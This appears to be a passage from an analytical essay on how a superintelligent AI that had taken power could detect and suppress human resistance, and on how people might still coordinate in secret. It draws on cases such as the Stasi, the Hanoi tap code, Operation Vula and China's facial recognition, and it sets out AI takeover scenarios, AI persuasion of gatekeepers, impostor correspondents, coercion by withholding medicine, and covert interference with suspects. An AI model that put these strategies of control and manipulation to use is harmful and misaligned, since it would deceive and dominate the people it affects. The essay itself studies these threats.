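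A group can limit the damage an informer does by dividing into cells whose members know only each other. Suppose 50 people form ten cells of five, and one person in ten informs. On average, about 30 of the 50 will be in cells without an informer, whereas a single informer in an undivided group could name everyone. However, somebody has to carry messages between the cells, and an informer in that job could expose several of them. The AI might also find the links between cells without an informer, by tracking who meets whom.

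Members can also change sides later. If each of 50 loyal members has a 1% chance per year of becoming an informer, the group has about a 60% chance of getting through one year without a betrayal and an 8% chance of getting through five.

### Impostors and persuasion

People informed for the Stasi for reasons including political conviction, a sense of duty, self-importance, fear of reprisals and hopes of professional or material gain, according to the German federal archive's page *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*. A custodian AI could offer far more than a Stasi officer, such as a cure for a dying child. If it controlled the supply of food or medicine, it could also threaten to withhold them from anyone who refused to inform.

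A superintelligent AI would also manage its informers better than the Stasi did. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* describes informers who didn't know about each other and often reported on one another, and officers who struggled to keep each informer's identity secret from the others. An AI that ran every informer could compare all their reports at once.

Some of the informers might not be people. The AI can write letters and imitate voices, so it can invent as many sympathetic strangers as it likes. The authentication tags described earlier stop it from impersonating somebody who already shares a key with the friends, but a stranger has no key yet. Suppose 1,000 people in a region are willing to write to strangers about resistance, and the AI invents 9,000 more. If an organiser picks five of the 10,000 at random, the chance that all five are human is about one in 100,000. Meeting in person would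 expose the invented correspondents unless the AI could build convincing human bodies, but it wouldn't reveal the human informers.

The AI could also announce that one person in ten works for it. If people believed this, they would hesitate to approach anyone, even if it was false. The Stasi used distrust in a similar way. Its informers took part in what the Bundesarchiv calls "psychic demolition", which included spreading rumours to ruin people's reputations and set members of opposition groups against each other.

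### AIvan and the people with the keys

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, an article summarising their report for the think tank RAND. The report asks how people could protect important systems from a superintelligence. In their scenario, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan begins by finding stored keys and eventually invents new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment from radio signals and adopting algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they turn to a one-time pad made from true randomness. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each layer forces AIvan to spend more time or energy and raises the chance that somebody notices it, though they don't promise perfect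 safety.

AIvan could also try to persuade someone to hand over the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that persuasion is "not assured", and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to authorise an action or by splitting a secret between them. Suppose AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard. If it needs all five guards to agree, and each decides independently, its chance of success is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

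A resistance group is in the opposite position, because the AI needs only one member to talk. If each of five members has the same 10% chance of talking, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Splitting a secret still protects specific information, such as where the group keeps its notebooks. If finding the notebooks takes three of the five members' shares, the AI has only about a 0.9% chance of persuading enough members. But splitting can't protect the group's existence or membership, because all five members know both.

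The figures are also too favourable to the guards if the AI finds an argument that works on most people, because the guards' decisions are then no longer independent. Critics of such safeguards point out that human attackers have already defeated several of the measures RAND recommends. The Stuxnet malware reached computers with no internet connection at an Iranian nuclear site. Neither shielding nor a cipher helps if the attacker persuades an insider to provide access.

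A little evidence on how well people resist comes from role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried, using only conversation, to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. He often succeeded, though some gatekeepers held out. We can't infer from a handful of low-stakes games how often a superintelligence would win, but they suggest that being determined to say no isn't enough. The refusals also fit Vermeer and Heitzenrater's view that persuasion sometimes fails.

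A failed attempt matters much more in RAND's scenario than it would under a custodian AI, because Alice and Bob live in a society that can respond when somebody catches AIvan. People the AI already rules have no authority to report it to, and the AI can try another member the next day.

### Why governments fail to see revolts coming

Even without an informer, the AI can try to predict who will rebel. Human governments have often been bad at this. Kuran (1989) offered an explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires*, published the year communist governments across Eastern Europe collapsed. People who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Everyone, including the opposition, can therefore underestimate how many people want change, and a small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can bring down a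 government that seemed secure.

Suppose a village has ten people. Ruth will protest even if she is alone. Omar will join if he sees one person protesting, Lena will join if she sees two, and so on up to the tenth villager, who needs to see nine. Ruth goes out, Omar joins her, then Lena, and soon the whole village is protesting. But if Omar is slightly more cautious and needs to see two people, Ruth protests alone, even though the other nine villagers are unchanged.

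In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that people dislike hiding their views and are personally worse off for doing so. That helps explain why they may stop so quickly once it seems safe to speak openly.

A custodian AI would know far more about the villagers than the East German government knew about its citizens. It might have recordings of everything Omar has said for years and be able to estimate his courage better than his friends can. But to predict the outcome, it would have to know whether he needs to see one person revolt before he joins, or two, and Omar himself may not know that until the day comes. A superintelligence could estimate the probabilities very accurately and still be unable to predict which village will revolt.

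### Common knowledge

Omar joins only because he can see Ruth. If all the villagers had to decide at the same moment in their own homes, he would have to expect her to go out, and Lena would have to expect both of them to go. A planned revolt depends on common knowledge, meaning everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A crowd in a public square creates common knowledge immediately, because the people there can all see each other.

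Private messages are much worse at this. Suppose the two friends will act only if each is certain that the other will, and one of them sends "dawn" by a courier who sometimes gets caught. The sender can't be certain that the message arrived, so the other friend sends a confirmation, but then can't be certain that the confirmation arrived. However many replies they exchange, whoever sent the last one can't be certain that it arrived.

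Real people will settle for being fairly sure, and a couple of confirmations may be enough for two friends. Reaching that confidence is much harder for 1,000 people who each hold a separate pad. Dividing a group into cells to protect it from informers makes this harder still, since members of one cell can't see whether the others are ready. The five-card trick avoids the problem by showing both players the answer at the same time, but they have to be at the same table.

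A rebellion therefore needs secrecy while people prepare and publicity when they act. A hand cipher helps with the preparation. A custodian AI could let people complain to each other in ciphers it can't read, and concentrate on preventing them from learning how many others feel the same way.

### Acting on a forecast

The AI also doesn't have to be sure that somebody will rebel before it acts. If an uprising has probability p and would do damage L, and preventing it would cost c, the AI gains by acting whenever

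p × L > c.

Suppose an uprising would be 10,000 times as bad for the AI as moving Ruth to another town. The AI should then move her if it thinks the chance that she will start one is greater than one in 10,000. If she encrypts her messages with a one-time pad, their contents can't change the AI's estimate of that chance, but the estimate may already be high enough without them. Nearly all the people it moved on such weak evidence would be harmless.

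Ruth might not realise that the AI had interfered. It could offer her a better job somewhere else, delay her train on the day of a meeting, or stir up a quarrel between her and Omar. But if it interfered too openly, it might make their neighbours angrier, so that they would need to see fewer protesters before joining in.

The AI would have trouble checking its own forecasts. If it moves Ruth and no uprising follows, that could mean that the move worked or that she was never going to protest. It could learn more by intervening in some towns and leaving similar ones alone, as in a medical trial.

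### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, measured how facial-recognition AI affects unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They compared these events with records of government purchases, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make this technology.

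Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading. Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so places with a lot of it might have a lot of protest even if it worked. A rise of one standard deviation in local unrest was followed in the next quarter by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in AI purchases.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunderstorms affect whether people protest. A statistical program selected the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. The researchers then checked if weather that favours protest had less effect on unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

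Protest-friendly weather raised unrest less where the police had more AI. With an average amount of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, it raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. When the police had bought cameras along with the AI, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference either, so the result is less likely to just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

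The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. The standard errors that Beraja and colleagues report give a 95% range from almost no reduction to about half. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI that the police had bought was within people's control, so some other difference between places could still explain part of the effect. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

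Even so, the technology in these contracts dates from 2019 or earlier and mostly recognised faces, without having to decipher anyone's messages. The police who bought it also hired fewer officers afterwards, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. A custodian AI could do the desk work itself and combine face recognition with all its other data on a person, so it could probably suppress much more than a quarter of the unrest.

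### The tap code in Hanoi

People have organised under closer observation than Chinese protesters face. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam held captured American airmen in Hanoi's Hoa Lo prison, often in solitary cells, and forbade them to communicate. In June 1965, as the prison filled up, guards put four of the men in one cell. One of them, Carlyle Harris, remembered a code that an instructor had shown him during a coffee break in survival training. The code arranges the alphabet in a square and uses C for K.

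| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| Row 2 | F | G | H | I | J |
| Row 3 | L | M | N | O | P |
| Row 4 | Q | R | S | T | U |
| Row 5 | V | W | X | Y | Z |

The sender taps the row number and then the column number. D is one tap followed by four. DAWN is 1-4, 1-1, 5-2, 3-3, which takes 20 taps.

In July the guards found a note that the four had left for another prisoner, and sent them back to solitary cells in different parts of the prison. This helped spread the code, because each man taught it to his new neighbours. By August most of the camp was using it. The prisoners abbreviated words to save taps. To ask a neighbour when he thought they would go home, a man could tap WN DO U TK WE GO HOME, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Inner Strength*.

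Prisoners also used the code to pass on orders. James Stockdale, the senior officer at a small prison the men called Alcatraz, wanted to tell the others how to resist a scheme that offered early release in return for cooperation. He signalled six 50-word messages with his fingers to a man across the courtyard, who tapped them through the walls on both sides. The messages reached every prisoner within two hours. CIA's *Intel Support to Communications* describes how Stockdale and others also communicated with American intelligence from inside the camps.

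The guards knew that the prisoners were communicating and punished them severely for it. The navy lieutenant Harry Jenkins spent 85 days in irons for contacting another prisoner, according to the museum's page *Brutality and Endurance*. But the North Vietnamese never stopped the communication. A guard could listen outside only one door at a time, and prisoners watched for his shadow under the door before they tapped. Because the guards missed most of the taps, the code's weakness hardly mattered.

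A custodian AI would hear them all with one microphone in each cell. It could also identify senders by the rhythm of their tapping, as experienced prisoners learned to do. The men sometimes rearranged the square or scrambled their messages in other ways, and after the war Stockdale gave American intelligence specialists a sample that they couldn't read. A superintelligence with years of recordings would probably do better. If the prisoners used a memorised one-time key instead, the AI couldn't read the messages, but it could still tell who was tapping to whom and move them out of earshot of each other.

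Some of the most valuable messages had no secret content. Harris and Berry (2019), in *Tap Code*, recall that a man who received the letters GBU, for "God bless you", also knew from them that he was not alone. An AI might let people send such messages because they seem harmless, or because it would learn from them whom people trust.

### Operation Vula

The African National Congress (ANC), a banned movement that fought white minority rule in South Africa, protected its messages with one-time pads. Until the mid-1980s its agents enciphered messages by hand, and a long report could take many hours or even days (Rijmenants, 2016, *Operation Vula*). In a radio transcript published by the Nelson Mandela Foundation, Tim Jenkin, an exiled member who worked on the ANC's communications, recalled that people inside the country often felt alienated because they couldn't receive instructions from abroad.

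Jenkin wrote a program that took its key from random data on floppy disks and erased each part of the data after use. In 1988 the ANC began Operation Vula, which smuggled ANC leaders back into South Africa and used Jenkin's system to keep them in touch with the leadership abroad. An agent enciphered a report on a laptop, recorded it on a cassette as modem tones, and played the tape from a randomly chosen pay phone to an answering machine in London. A report now arrived within an hour or two. Nelson Mandela could also communicate with the network from prison through his lawyers.

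The police missed almost all of this for two years. Mac Maharaj, who commanded the operation, had been living underground in South Africa since July 1988. Other ANC members had heard that he was desperately ill in the Soviet Union, according to Howard Barrell's history of the ANC's strategy, as quoted by South African History Online. The police couldn't listen to every pay phone, and anyone who overheard a call would have heard only what sounded like a fax machine.

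Vula's secrecy ended in July 1990. Barrell writes that an informer told the police in Durban about some ANC members who were giving militants military training, and that the resulting raid unexpectedly led them to the larger operation. In the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, a police captain claims to have recruited Charles Ndaba as an informer in 1988, two years before Ndaba joined Vula. The police arrested Ndaba and another member, Mbuso Shabalala, and later killed them both. Mail & Guardian's *Remembering comrades lost* (2004) reports that the police first tortured them for information about the operation.

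The police also found disks that listed members' names, safe houses and British telephone numbers. Toupin (2020) recounts in *Technically Subversive* that in one safe house they found printouts of deciphered messages. The police could read these without attacking the pad. Jenkin changed the keys and had the network running again within 24 hours, and Toupin writes that it stayed in use for another year.

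A custodian AI that monitored every telephone would probably notice the system within days. Callers hid their identities by choosing pay phones at random, but their calls still went to a few answering machines in London and carried unusual sounds. If the AI ruled the whole world, the ANC would also have no safe office in London from which to run the network. But the AI, like the South African police, could not read old messages once the users had destroyed the key and every readable copy.

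It is hard to say how much the secure messages achieved. Toupin found no evidence that the system contributed significantly to the end of apartheid, though it did let leaders thousands of kilometres apart plan together.

### The California hunger strike

In 2013, prisoners in California organised a much larger protest with very little secrecy. Its leaders were in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay State Prison, where the state kept men it considered gang members alone in windowless cells for more than 22 hours a day, in some cases for decades. Officials had put four influential men from rival groups in the same corridor, close enough to talk. They agreed on a list of demands and in 2012 called for an end to violence between racial groups in the state's prisons. They then announced, months in advance, that a hunger strike would begin on 8 July 2013.

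Relatives, lawyers and sympathetic newspapers spread the date of the hunger strike. About 30,000 prisoners refused meals at the start, and the last strikers continued for 60 days. In 2015 the state settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop isolating prisoners indefinitely just because they belonged to a gang.

The officials could read the prisoners' mail and knew the date, but they couldn't learn from any letter how many people would join. Two strikes in 2011 had involved about 6,600 and 12,000 prisoners at their peaks. In Kuran's terms, thousands of isolated people had learned from those strikes that many others shared their anger, and they all knew from the public announcement when to act.

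A custodian AI would have noticed the announcement, and after two earlier strikes it could probably have predicted the number of participants fairly well. It would also have had better ways to prevent the protest. It could have kept the four men out of earshot of each other, stopped the news from spreading, or let the prisoners in each building think they were striking alone.

If the strike had started anyway, knowing about it would not have ended it. California's prisoners had courts, reporters and families who could put pressure on the state. People under a custodian AI would have no such outside help, and an AI that didn't care about them as individuals could feed them by force or let them die. But an AI that depended on human work would lose that work when 30,000 people stopped, even if it had read all their plans.

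## What a custodian AI would have to suppress

The California officials could read the prisoners' mail, but the prisoners still went on strike. To prevent such coordination, a custodian AI might try to take away whatever lets people plan together. It could ban the teaching of mathematics, which includes the theory of ciphers. It could suppress only knowledge of ciphers, or end private communication. Or it could allow all of these and monitor what people build and do.

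### Mathematics teaching

A ban on mathematics would not stop people from using a one-time pad. The sender needs an alphabet in a fixed order and can either count along it or slide two strips of paper against each other. Suppose Ruth writes the alphabet twice in a row on a long strip and once on a short strip. To encipher D with the key letter X, she slides the short strip until its A sits below the first D on the long one. She then finds X on the short strip and copies the letter above it, which is A. She would get the same answer by numbering the letters from 0, adding 3 for D and 23 for X, and subtracting 26.

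People who can't read can still use Shannon's yes-or-no cipher, in which a secret coin toss decides whether "yes" means yes or the opposite. To prevent this, the AI would have to raise people who don't understand what "the opposite" means.

A strict ban would also take away the tags that stop forgery and the lines that split a secret, because both use multiplication and remainders, which people would never have learned. Nobody could prove that the one-time pad is secure either, though it existed for about sixty years before anyone proved this.

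An AI would have better reasons to worry about mathematicians. Designing a rival AI takes far more mathematics than enciphering DAWN, and a ban on advanced teaching might slow it down. But a ban that extended to arithmetic would do enormous harm, because people couldn't work out a dose of medicine, keep accounts or cut a roof beam to length unless the AI did it for them. The "rational autocrat" in Thompson's model lives on what people produce, so such a ban would make it poorer.

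### Signals that two people agree on beforehand

Some secret messages need no cipher in the ordinary sense. Suppose Ruth and Omar meet once, unobserved, and agree that Ruth will use the colour of her shirt at Saturday's market to tell Omar whether to go ahead. They toss a coin to decide which colour means "go ahead".

| Coin | Ruth means "go" | Ruth means "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red shirt | Blue shirt |
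| Tails | Blue shirt | Red shirt |

The AI sees a red shirt. If Ruth means "go", the chance of red is one half, and if she means "wait", it is also one half. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the AI's estimate where it was:

P(go | red) = P(go).

The shirt is a one-time pad with a single coin toss as the key, so it is just as secure. If Ruth and Omar skip the toss and decide that red means go, Omar will still understand her, but the AI may guess the meaning. They also need a new toss for each Saturday, because if a pumping station fails an hour after Ruth appears in red, the AI may work out what red meant that day.

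Ruth should be someone who already wears both colours about equally often. If she used to wear red one Saturday in ten and now wears it every other week, each Saturday gives the AI about 0.74 bits of evidence that something has changed. After ten Saturdays, the odds in favour of a change would typically be more than 100 to 1.

If the AI put everyone in uniform, Ruth could still signal by which hand she carries her basket in or which way she walks round the fountain. Any choice that one person can make and another can see can be a signal, so the AI can't write a complete list of signals to forbid. It could instead take the choice away, for example by drawing lots for everybody's clothes each morning, but it would have to do the same for every visible thing that people decide for themselves.

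Such signals, like the digits hidden in letters, work only between people who have already talked, so the AI would do better to target that earlier conversation than the shirt.

### Knowledge of ciphers

The AI could remove every book about ciphers and punish anyone who taught them. Most people would never think of a one-time pad without help, so the ban would probably keep many groups from using one.

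But Miller and Vernam came up with the one-time pad separately, decades apart, and others could do so again. Suppose one person in ten million would think of it unprompted. In a population of 8 billion, that would be 800 people. If the rate were a hundred times lower, there would still be eight. Each could teach it to a friend in a few minutes.

This may be too pessimistic about the ban. Miller and Vernam both worked with telegraphs, at a time when telegraph codes were common. People who had never seen a coded message might be much less likely to invent an unbreakable one. A ban that lasted for generations could therefore work fairly well, but in the first generation many people would still remember how the one-time pad works.

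An AI might gain more by altering books on ciphers than by banning them, because people would learn from an open ban that ciphers are worth having. Codebreakers have done best against people who trusted something that merely resembled a one-time pad, such as a key made from two loops of tape or a page that somebody had printed twice. If a textbook taught readers to stretch a short key with a formula, they would write freely in a cipher the AI could read.

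Suppressing knowledge makes more sense when one person can use it alone. Colonial South Carolina allowed the execution of enslaved people who taught others to use poisonous plants, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes*. A person who learned to make a poison could harm someone the same day. Learning to use a one-time pad is less immediately dangerous, because the learner still has to find a second person, share a key and then act on the messages.

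Under this ban, people would lose some history, some puzzles and the chance to keep a diary private, which is less than they would lose under a ban on arithmetic. Enforcing the ban would be more intrusive than the ban itself, because the AI would have to listen to parents talking to their children.

### Bans on secret messages in war and slavery

Governments have tried to stop secret messages without suppressing the knowledge behind them. During the Second World War, the United States censored communications that crossed its borders. More than a million letters a day passed through its postal stations, and at the peak more than ten thousand people worked there.

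Wartime censors couldn't examine every letter for a hidden code, so they stopped whole kinds of content that might contain one. The flyingpenguin blog post *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war* quotes the final report of Byron Price, who directed the Office of Censorship. Price wrote that postal censors had to stop international chess games because "the symbols might or might not be entirely innocent". They also stopped knitting instructions, students' grades and infants' scribbles. On international telephone calls, people could not use numbers or words that a censor might take for a code.

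Chess can carry a message. Vice's *The Spy Who Checkmated Me* retells a 1918 magazine story about an actress in France who sent a chess problem abroad through a diplomat. The pieces supposedly marked the positions of French reserve troops on a map divided into 64 squares. In 2009 Abdelrahman Desoky and Mohamed Younis published a system called Chestega that converts text into binary digits, then into squares on the board. Desoky warned that a wrong move would give the message away, and preferred to hide data in games that people had already played.

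Two players could also hide a message in a real game. Suppose Ruth has two equally good moves on 30 of her turns and would normally choose between them at random. If she chooses with enciphered digits instead, the game carries 30 binary digits, or six letters at five digits each. A superintelligence could analyse every move perfectly and find nothing wrong, because a player with no message would have made one of the same two moves. To stop such messages, it would have to ban the game or choose the moves itself.

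American censorship did catch spies. In February 1942 censors found invisible writing in a letter from New York to a suspicious address in Spain. The FBI compared the handwriting with baggage declarations by passengers from Portugal and identified Ernest Lehmitz, who ran a boarding house for sailors on Staten Island. Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer, avoided detection at first. She wrote to Buenos Aires about broken dolls, by which she apparently meant damaged warships, and put her customers' return addresses on the envelopes. But the Buenos Aires address was wrong, so the Argentine post office returned the letters to the customers, and one customer went to the FBI.

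The censors also caught boys sending each other club messages in fruit juice and vinegar. Nobody could tell these from a spy's letters without investigating, so FBI agents had to visit the boys' parents. British censors' collection of codes included a letter from one convent to another written in pictures. British Online Archives' *Secret Codes in the Second World War* explains one of the letter's puzzles, in which a drawing of a wound, *herida* in Spanish, stands between a K and an S to make *queridas*, or "dear".

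Even in wartime, censors had to let some codes through because international business depended on them. The Office of Censorship approved nine commercial codes and required senders to mark which one they used. Servicemen and their families could also send cheap radiograms chosen from a numbered list of standard texts. Time's *Censors, Butt Out* gives number 1 as "Letter received. Many thanks" and number 85 as "Son born". A list like this stops people from writing a ciphertext, but Ruth and Omar could still agree beforehand that "Letter received" means "go".

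Price's office claimed that nobody had reported a merchant ship lost because of intercepted messages. That is some evidence that the restrictions worked, although censors don't usually find out when they miss a code.

Even in peacetime, people in France generally needed official permission to use strong encryption until the late 1990s. When Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced the end of most of these limits in 1999, he said the law had greatly restricted cryptography without letting the authorities fight crime effectively. A government is much less likely to find a notebook of random letters than to find encryption in software that companies sell, which it can inspect.

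About 20 white people and at least 100 enslaved people died in South Carolina's Stono Rebellion of 1739, according to *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740*. The next year the colony passed *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, which fined owners and overseers £10 for letting enslaved people beat drums or blow horns. The South Carolina Encyclopedia attributes the ban to fear that the music might awaken a revolutionary impulse, but the Act's wording is about signalling, since it describes loud instruments that could "give sign or notice to one another of their wicked designs".

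Under the Act, anyone who taught an enslaved person to write forfeited £100, the same penalty as for cutting out an enslaved person's tongue. The Act gives only "great inconveniences" as the reason, but enslaved people needed a signed ticket to leave a plantation, and someone who could write could forge one.

The colony added other controls to these bans. The Act took away enslaved people's boats and their right to trade, because both gave them a chance "to plot and confederate together". It allowed anyone to whip enslaved men found on a high road in a group of more than seven with no white person accompanying them, and it fined owners who left a plantation without a white resident. Courts could hear enslaved people's unsworn evidence against each other, which made informing easier. The text of the Act can't show how well these measures worked, but the lawmakers evidently thought that silencing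 drums was not enough. A ban on drums does not stop people from signalling with ordinary objects, such as a hoe left leaning against a particular fence.

### Private communication

To make new signals impossible, the AI would have to control contact between people. It could keep everyone apart, but separate cells would not be enough, since the prisoners in Hanoi communicated through the walls. The AI would have to stop people from seeing or hearing each other, or leaving traces for each other to find. Machines would have to bring up the children. If the AI kept people because it cared about them slightly or wanted their work, isolating them this way would defeat much of its purpose.

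Constant presence would restrict people less. They could meet as long as the AI saw and heard everything, which would make it adversary C. Signals and keys agreed before the watching began would still work, but nobody could agree on new ones unobserved. Children born under C would never have a private moment in which to share a key, and Maurer's proof shows that they couldn't create a reliable one in the open.

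Maurer's exception for people with related private observations might not help them if C can guess what they observed. Suppose two sisters eat from the same pot, and each remembers on which evenings the stew tasted too salty. No camera records a taste, so in principle they could compare blocks of these memories, as Ruth and Omar did with the faint satellite signal, and distil a key. But C would know how much salt went into the pot and how each sister usually reacts to it. If it could guess their memories as well as they could guess each other's, they might have little or no secret left to extract.

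C could therefore end most hand secrecy within about a lifetime, without banning any book. The effect on people is harder to estimate, but wartime letters give some idea. The Australian War Memorial records that Corporal Thomas Neeman, an Australian serving abroad, told his wife that the thought of the censors' eyes gave him "an attack of modesty". According to PBS, a researcher found more than 500 confiscated American letters, some with graphic sexual language. Censors also intercepted letters in foreign languages, although many servicemen came from immigrant families and found it easier to write home in those languages.

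People might mind surveillance less if it were unobtrusive. Some American military censors added friendly postscripts to soldiers' letters, and Time reports that the War Department ordered them to stop because the postscripts reminded people too forcefully that someone was reading. A custodian AI could avoid such reminders and would probably learn more as a result.

A lot would also depend on what the AI did with what it heard. Price warned that censorship would go "dangerously afield" unless it kept strictly to its basic purposes. If the AI acted only on plans for sabotage, people might go on flirting, quarrelling and complaining about the AI much as before. But their only evidence that it was limiting itself this way would be its word and its past behaviour.

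### Watching materials and actions

A plan does the AI no harm until somebody carries it out, which requires building or breaking something. If the AI can prevent that, it doesn't need to know what people said to each other first.

A custodian AI's success would depend on how long the visible part of a plot takes. Suppose the AI needs an hour to notice and stop a suspicious act. Building a rival AI takes months of visible work, so the custodian AI could stop it even if the builders had corresponded for years in an unbreakable cipher. Opening the gates of a dam might take ten minutes. If 200 people did that at 200 dams at noon, the AI would be too late everywhere, unless it had already locked the gates or put a machine beside each one. Secret planning is therefore most useful for quick, simultaneous attacks, and the AI can defend against many of those by protecting the targets.

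Rival AIs should be easier to prevent than sabotage, since people could not train one by hand. Training a large language model in the early 2020s took roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If all 8 billion people did one operation every ten seconds, day and night, they would need about 40 million years.

A better method might take far fewer operations, though. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a dangerous computer might be small enough to hide. Without a reliable estimate of the minimum size, an AI would need a wide safety margin, and might ration computers or build controls into all of them.

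People would lose private chip factories, and perhaps some chemistry and engineering, but they could keep their schools, letters and unrecorded conversations. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a similar future as likely, one in which humanity would permanently lose control but people could live as well as a relatively small amount of resources allowed.

### An argument about drone police

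In comments on Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), users of the forum LessWrong discussed how closely a ruling AI would have to watch humans. One commenter thought that an AI with godlike abilities might well leave the Earth alone, since it would give up very little by doing so. The objection was that humans might build another AI, which could break out and threaten the first.

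One proposed solution was for the ruling AIs to police people by giving each person many small superintelligent drones, which would observe them continually and restrain any dangerous physical action. The AIs would also put controls in all computers and robots. People could go about their lives in great wealth, and the arrangement would use a tiny part of the solar system's resources.

A sceptic replied that this might not hold for long enough, recalling a figure of 10³⁶ years for how long life could last in this universe. In that time, somebody like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, might work out in their head how to program a general AI, share the idea and find a hidden place to run it.

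Such long periods do change the problem. If people have the same chance q of escaping control each year, the chance that they fail to do so for T years is

(1 − q)ᵀ.

For the AI to be 99% safe over a century, q has to be below about one in 10,000. Over the sun's remaining five billion years, it has to be below about one in 500 billion. But there is no reason for q to stay the same. The AI could learn from every attempt and improve its drones. People who escaped its notice would still have to defeat it, and they would have to share the idea in front of the drones. A one-time pad wouldn't help them unless they already had a key.

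Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter doubted that the AI would have to watch people closely. If it had far more computing power than people could ever assemble on Earth, it could let them build computers and easily defeat any AI they trained. The reply was that an army of a billion would hardly notice a hundred soldiers, but it is less certain that an AI could ignore another with a trillionth of its computing power.

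A custodian AI has to weigh the damage a rival might do against the resources the drones would use. If the drones use as few resources as their proposer thought, even a very small danger would justify them, so the AI might watch people closely without needing to. Drones that followed everyone everywhere would also amount to adversary C, even if their only task was to prevent dangerous actions.

### Forethought's nightwatchman

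Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a deliberately narrow superintelligence for settlements around other stars, where help against an aggressor might take millions of years to arrive. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman" AI, named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and property. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anything else in the settlement. It would stop people from seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise leave them to govern themselves.

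Even this short list requires much surveillance. The nightwatchman would have to detect work on superweapons, spacecraft launches and attempts to interfere with its own monitoring. It would probably have to audit computers, and might have to monitor every large industrial facility in the star system. Forethought suggests varying the effort with the danger. Some tax evasion could go undetected, but checks on anything that could destroy the universe would have to be extremely reliable.

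None of this requires a ban on ciphers, as long as dangerous projects need large facilities. Forethought leaves open whether they do, because that depends on what the most advanced technology turns out to require. If someone could build a superweapon in a garden shed, the nightwatchman would have to look inside every shed, and even its narrow purpose would make it something close to adversary C. The rule against interfering with its monitoring could also expand, because an overcautious nightwatchman might count a private conversation as interference.

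Forethought says it would probably oppose a nightwatchman if nobody could guarantee that it would enforce only the agreed rules, since technology for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. People under a custodian AI would have no such guarantee, because the AI would have taken power without asking them. It might still limit its surveillance if it cared a little about their privacy or wanted them to work willingly. Otherwise, once cameras and drones were cheap, it would have no reason to watch only factories.

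### The four choices compared

The AI's gain from each choice depends on what it can already see. Adversary A reads everything people transmit, B also has sensors in many places, and C observes everyone all the time.

| | Adversary A | Adversary B | Adversary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban mathematics teaching | The pad still works, because people can slide strips of paper or toss coins | The pad still works, but the ban may slow work on a rival AI | The ban adds little, because C already sees every written calculation |
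| Ban knowledge of ciphers | A can remove lessons from the post but can't hear people teach each other | Ciphers become rarer, but people can teach or reinvent them where B has no sensors | C can stop nearly all teaching, but people who already share a key can use it in their heads |
| End private communication | A can block letters but can't prevent meetings | B can break up many meetings but misses some places | People can't make new secret agreements, but signals from before the watching began still work |
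| Ban none of these, and watch materials and actions | A can't do this, because it sees only messages | B can probably stop large projects such as chip factories, but may miss small acts of sabotage | C can stop both, unless the damage happens faster than it can respond |
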